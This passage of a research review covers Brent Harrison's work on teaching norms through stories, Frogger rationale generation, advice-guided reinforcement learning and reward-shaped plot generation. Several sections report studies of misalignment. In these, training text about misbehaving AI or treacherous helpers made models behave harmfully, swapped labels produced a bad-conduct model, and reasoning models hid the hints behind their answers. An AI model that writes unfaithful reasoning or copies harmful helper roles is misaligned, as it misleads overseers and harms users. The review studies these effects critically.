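The largest reduction, on *ROCStories*, came from a classifier that was not trained on *Goofus & Gallant*. The comic-trained classifier did not transfer well to those stories, so Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained another from scratch. This is surprising, because stories about jogging or taking a test seem closer to the comic than stories about spaceships do. For *Plotto* and science fiction, they further trained the comic-trained classifier on labeled sentences from each collection. The study shows that a classifier's judgments can change what a language model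 writes, but it provides little evidence that training on the comic alone is enough.

Peng and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with those of a standard sentiment tool on 600 science fiction sentences, half of them written by GPT-2. The labels matched only 53% of the time, which helps to answer the objection that the classifier merely detects cheerful and gloomy language.

### Whose norms

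The classifier learned the norms that one American publisher considers suitable for children. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge this in both the 2020 and 2021 papers, and reply that anyone with a suitable collection from another culture can retrain the model. The software allows this, but they concede in the 2021 paper that such collections are not particularly common. *Goofus & Gallant* is unusual in showing right and wrong conduct side by side, with the same character always in the right. If a culture's stories were more ambiguous, people would have to label them, and they would disagree about the labels.

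Norms also change within a culture. The researchers removed 562 of the 1,462 plot events in *Plotto* because the book contains openly racist and misogynistic material. A classifier trained on stories from 1928 might have learned to classify some of it as acceptable. Removing those events was reasonable, but it relied on the researchers' own judgment, and Riedl had once hoped to avoid that kind of curation.

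The 2021 paper calls normative alignment a subset of value alignment, but that holds only where a society's norms benefit people.

The classifier is also limited because it reads one sentence at a time. Taking money from a drawer may be theft or part of a cashier's job, depending on what came before. Quixote kept track of earlier events but could not distinguish right from wrong. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge the classifier's limitation in 2020 but offer no solution, and the 2021 agents still evaluate each action from a single description.

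They also warn that anyone could swap the labels and produce a model that favors Goofus-like behavior. They suggest that further demonstrations of good conduct might correct an agent trained with such a model. That could help if the swap were accidental or made by an outsider, but not if the developer wants a harmful agent, because the developer also chooses the demonstrations.

Harrison and Al Nahian have continued to work with the comic. The baseline models in the 2025 dataset paper by Al Nahian and colleagues still left room for improvement.

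### Stories in the training of language models

Recent experiments test more directly whether a language model's training text affects its behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training the models to be assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them. However, the documents were about AI, so the results provide little evidence on whether a model would learn human norms from ordinary fiction.

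*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to Harrison and Riedl's idea because its experiments used stories about people. The researchers further trained language models on short synthetic stories in which, for example, one character helps another. When the helpers in the stories turned harmful after an insult, the trained assistant did the same. This supports the 2016 hypothesis that a machine can pick up behavior from stories, here without a plot graph or a hand-built reward function. But the assistant picked up bad behavior from characters whose role resembled its own. Riedl had wanted machines to read everything, including stories about antiheroes, in the hope that the average would be sound. If a model learns most from the characters it resembles, a few stories about treacherous helpers could influence its behavior more than the average of everything it reads.

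## Harrison's research on explanations, advice and story generation

Harrison's papers on stories and norms are about what an agent ought to do. He has also worked on how an agent can explain its actions and take advice, and on how a person can choose the ending of a story that a program writes. He was the first author of one of the papers below and a co-author of the others, mostly with Riedl. The experiments were small, and most of them used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of logs.

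### Explaining actions in human terms

A literal account of why a Q-learning agent chose an action is a comparison of numbers, which is little help to someone working alongside a robot that has just done something odd. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed giving such people a rationalization instead, an explanation in the words a person might have used if they had taken the same action. Harrison was the second of four authors and, according to the paper, contributed equally with Upol Ehsan of Georgia Tech.

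The training data came from twelve people who thought aloud while playing Frogger. They sent their recordings to a transcription service and matched each remark to a move, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any position and move. The grammar supplied more training examples and correct answers to test against.

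The researchers then treated explanation as translation and used an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation. Its input is the position before the move, the move and the position afterward, all written as a string of symbols. The encoder compresses the string into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into a sentence, one word at a time.

To score the network, a program found the grammar's closest match to each sentence the network wrote and checked whether the right rule had produced that match. The network was right 78%, 69% and 80% of the time on three maps with increasing numbers of obstacles. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. These scores show that the sentences suited the situation, but not that they gave the agent's reasons, because the grammar produces sentences from the positions and the move without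 using the agent's expected rewards.

Ehsan and Harrison's team also asked 53 adults to imagine living in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. The participants watched three robots make identical moves. One rationalized its moves, one announced them ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. This was a weak test, since neither of the other robots gave a reason in words.

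Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) stopped using the grammar in *Automated Rationale Generation*. Harrison was the fourth of five authors. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move while they explained it aloud. Speech-recognition software transcribed the explanations and the players corrected the text, which yielded more than 2,000 examples.

The researchers trained two versions of the network. The focused-view version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and the complete-view version received the whole board. For one move, the focused-view version produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The complete-view version produced a longer explanation about which logs would arrive in time. In that explanation, the word "law" appeared in place of "log" once, probably because the speech software had misheard a player.

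In the first of two studies, 128 people rated explanations for how human they sounded, how well they justified the move, how much they helped people understand it, and how much confidence they inspired. Both versions scored higher than randomly picked remarks from the players, and lower than those the researchers had chosen as the best. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly. More of them had confidence in the agent with the complete view (48 to 15). More of them also preferred it for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

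However, human players made the moves in both studies, and the network generated reasons for them afterward. Participants who rated whether an explanation helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did" were therefore rating explanations of moves that a human had chosen.

### Whether the explanations are true

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how a model reached its decision. A text generator trained on human explanations, as both Frogger systems are, mainly produces plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. The paper describes the danger of a judge relying on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

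Ehsan and colleagues had conceded in 2017 that a rationalization need not reflect the agent's true decision-making, although it must still give some insight into what the agent is doing. They argued that people explain themselves in the same way. Someone who has no conscious access to the cause of an action may invent a plausible reason on the spot, and listeners still accept it as some insight into that person's mind. Rationalizations are also fast and require no technical knowledge, and users who need more accuracy can add other methods. In 2019 the group switched to the term "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

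The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a person's invented reason at least comes from the mind that acted. The Frogger explanations come from a separate network that learned from other players, and it could give the same sensible reason for a move that resulted from faulty training. This matters most after a failure, when, according to the 2017 paper, people are likely to want explanations so that they can retrain the agent or report a bug. One participant in the 2019 study preferred the detailed explanations because they would make it possible to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the explanations contain no record of the agent's reasoning, so a repair based on them could easily miss the fault.

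People's preference for the complete view makes this worse. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later paper without Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl explain that the focused view matches what the agent considers, while they expected the complete view to use information the agent's algorithm ignores. About three-quarters of participants therefore had more confidence in the version further from the agent's actual decision-making. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that designers should sometimes aim for reasonable skepticism instead of acceptance.

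The same question now arises for language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test this reasoning by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of these cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justified their answers to ordinary questions without disclosing the biases behind them, which it calls "implicit post-hoc rationalization."

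Written reasoning has one advantage over the Frogger explanations: it comes before the answer and can influence it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A Frogger agent never needs its explanation to perform well, because the explanation comes after the move.

### Taking advice

Advice only has to help the agent choose a better action, not describe what caused one. Harrison's papers on advice start from the problem that trial and error is slow, and they all allow for advisers who make mistakes. The agents in these papers rely on advice early in training and more on their own experience later.

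For *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017), Krening, Harrison and four colleagues had five people explain how to play a Mario Bros. game. A sentiment-analysis program trained on movie reviews sorted their sentences into advice (positive) and warnings (negative). At first, 84% of the sentences it classified as negative in one set of explanations were not warnings. After the researchers reduced these errors, the program was about 85% accurate.

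The agent gives each advised action a temporary value of +2,000 and each action it was warned against a value of −2,000, both far larger than any real reward. For example, a person might advise walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warn against walking right into enemies. When a coin and an enemy are both present, walking right scores 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 and jumping right scores 2,000, so the agent jumps. After the agent has tried the advice a set number of times in a situation, it drops the temporary value and uses only learned values.

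The agent performed better with advice than without it and recovered from deliberately bad advice. But for this test, the researchers used survey answers that already paired objects with actions, so the agent did not have to interpret the spoken explanations.

In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl wanted to use advice from one Frogger map to help an agent on maps it had never seen. They trained a network to translate in the opposite direction, from a sentence to the position and move it describes. In a new position, the program finds the stored sentence that best fits the position and one of the available moves. It then calculates how strongly that sentence supports each move.

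The agent combines this advice with its own experience through policy shaping:

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_lc(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_lc(a′)

Pr_q(a) is the probability of action a according to experience, Pr_lc(a) is its probability according to the advice, and the sum runs over all available actions.

A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how much the advice counts:

Pr_lc(a) = e^(L(a)/τ) / Σ e^(L(a′)/τ)

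L(a) is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to action a. Suppose L is −1 for the advised move and −2 for the only other move, and experience alone gives the advised move a 30% chance. With τ at 0.5, the advice alone gives that move an 88% chance, and the combined chance is 76%. With τ at 5, the advice is nearly neutral at 55%, and the combined chance falls to 34%. Harrison and colleagues start with a small τ and raise it during training, so the agent can eventually disregard bad advice.

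They tested this with simulated teachers, whose sentences came from a grammar based on human remarks. One teacher used the right grammar rule 80% of the time and the other 60%, and both otherwise picked a rule at random. On three new maps, agents with either teacher outperformed both an agent without advice and one that had the same example moves but no sentences. The paper presents the gains as learning curves and gives no single figure for the improvement. In the harder condition, where a fifth of the agent's actions went wrong at random, only the agents with language advice settled on a good policy for the middle map within 25,000 training episodes.

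On two maps in the easier condition, the less accurate teacher produced the better agent. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the network had memorized parts of the cleaner data and that the extra errors helped it generalize. Random errors are a mild test, because a human teacher who misunderstands the game would make the same mistake every time, and the network would learn it.

The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from language. The agent with example moves had no neural network to extend them to new positions, while the agents with language advice did. A network trained on the moves alone would have been a fairer comparison.

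Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, moved to a three-dimensional maze in a clone of the game Minecraft. Harrison was the second of four authors. Here the advice was a recommended action from a simulated adviser, with no language involved. A component called an arbiter decides whether the agent acts at random, follows its own neural network or listens to the adviser. The arbiter uses the network's current prediction error, l, to set the chance of passing a "confidence check" that sends the agent to the adviser:

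p = 1 / (1 − ln √(l / l_max))

This chance is 1 when the error equals l_max, the highest error seen so far, and about 0.3 when the error has fallen to a hundredth of l_max. A second check makes the agent rely more on its own network when the adviser keeps disagreeing with it.

With accurate advice, the agent learned a difficult maze faster and more reliably than an agent without an adviser, but it did no better on an easy map. When the advice was only 50% accurate, it did about as well as the agent without an adviser. The second check, meant to protect against bad advisers, slightly slowed learning when the advice was good, and Lin and colleagues could not tell whether it helped when the advice was bad.

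By 2021 Harrison's group at Kentucky was using real human language. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, with Harrison as the last of four authors, reused 1,935 of the spoken explanations from the 2019 Frogger study as advice. One network looks at an image of the game and writes a sentence of advice, and a second turns the image and the sentence into a score for each action. The agent adds these scores to its own:

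a = softmax(α A_adv + (1 − α) A_exp)

A_adv holds the scores from advice, and A_exp holds those from experience. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The weight α falls in steps, reaching zero after about 6,000 of the 10,500 training episodes.

The agent with advice quickly learned to reach the goal, while the one without it struggled for the first 3,000 episodes. The difference was greater when the only rewards were 400 points for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The agent without advice then learned to stand still, because standing still carried no penalty. The agent with advice reached the goal and kept reaching it after the advice ended. As in Harrison's 2017 experiment, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the human moves recorded with them.

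These methods were designed to help an agent earn its existing reward sooner, and they would not be a good way to teach values. The agent recovers from bad advice because reward eventually outweighs it, and reward would outweigh moral advice in the same way. If someone told the pharmacy robot to pay but its reward favored theft, it might pay at first and then learn to steal.

### Steering a story toward an ending

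In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) used rewards to shape stories, the reverse of Quixote's use of stories to shape an agent's rewards. Harrison was the fifth of six authors. Language models of the time generated one event after another with no set ending, and the researchers wanted to specify how a plot should end.

They trained a model on movie summaries with soap-opera plots. They turned each sentence into an event with a subject, verb, object and modifier, and replaced specific words with general categories, so "meet" stood for a class of similar verbs. The goal was for the story to end with a verb from a chosen class, either "admire", which stood for falling in love, or "marry".

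Rewarding the model only when it reached the goal would have given it too little to learn from, so the researchers calculated a reward for every verb v from its relation to the goal verb g in the existing stories:

r₁(v) = log Σ (l_s − d_s(v, g))

r₂(v) = log (k_v,g / N_v)

R(v) = α × r₁(v) × r₂(v)

The sum covers the stories in which v comes before g. In each story s, l_s is the number of events and d_s is the number of events between the two verbs, so r₁ is higher for verbs that appear close to the goal. N_v is the number of times v occurs in all the stories, k_v,g is the number of times it occurs before g, and α rescales the result. During training, a high reward for an event makes the model more likely to produce it again.

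The formula can't work as printed. The fraction in r₂ is never more than 1, so its logarithm is never positive. If two verbs precede a wedding equally often, the one closer to the wedding gets the lower reward, which is the opposite of what the researchers intended. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't fix this, so the program presumably adjusted the two parts before combining them.

To stop the model from jumping straight to the ending, the researchers also sorted the verbs into groups by reward and required each new verb to come from the next group.

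| Source of stories | Ends in "admire" | Average events | Ends in "marry" | Average events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stories | 20.3% | 7.6 | 24.6% | 7.4 |
| Original model | 35.5% | 7.1 | 39.9% | 6.9 |
| Rewards only | 15.8% | 7.3 | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Rewards and verb groups | 94.3% | 4.9 | 93.4% | 5.8 |

On average, the full method reached the goal 93.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the original model. But using rewards without the verb groups worked worse than using no rewards, so the method's success depended on restricting the model's choice of verbs. The full method also produced shorter stories.

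For the human evaluation, 26 people translated events back into plain sentences. The researchers recruited 175 participants to rate the stories and excluded 25 who had not answered all the questions. The remaining 150 rated the full method's stories significantly higher than the original model's for plausible order and following a single plot. Their ratings of overall quality and enjoyment did not differ significantly. The sample contained only five stories from each model.

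A story could also reach the goal verb without reaching the intended ending. One story from the full method counts as a success because it ends with an event in the "admire" class, but the translators rendered that event as "They adored the party," and no characters fall in love.

Riedl's group continued this work without Harrison. In *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021) applied reinforcement learning to a larger, transformer-based language model because such models were still hard to direct toward a particular ending.
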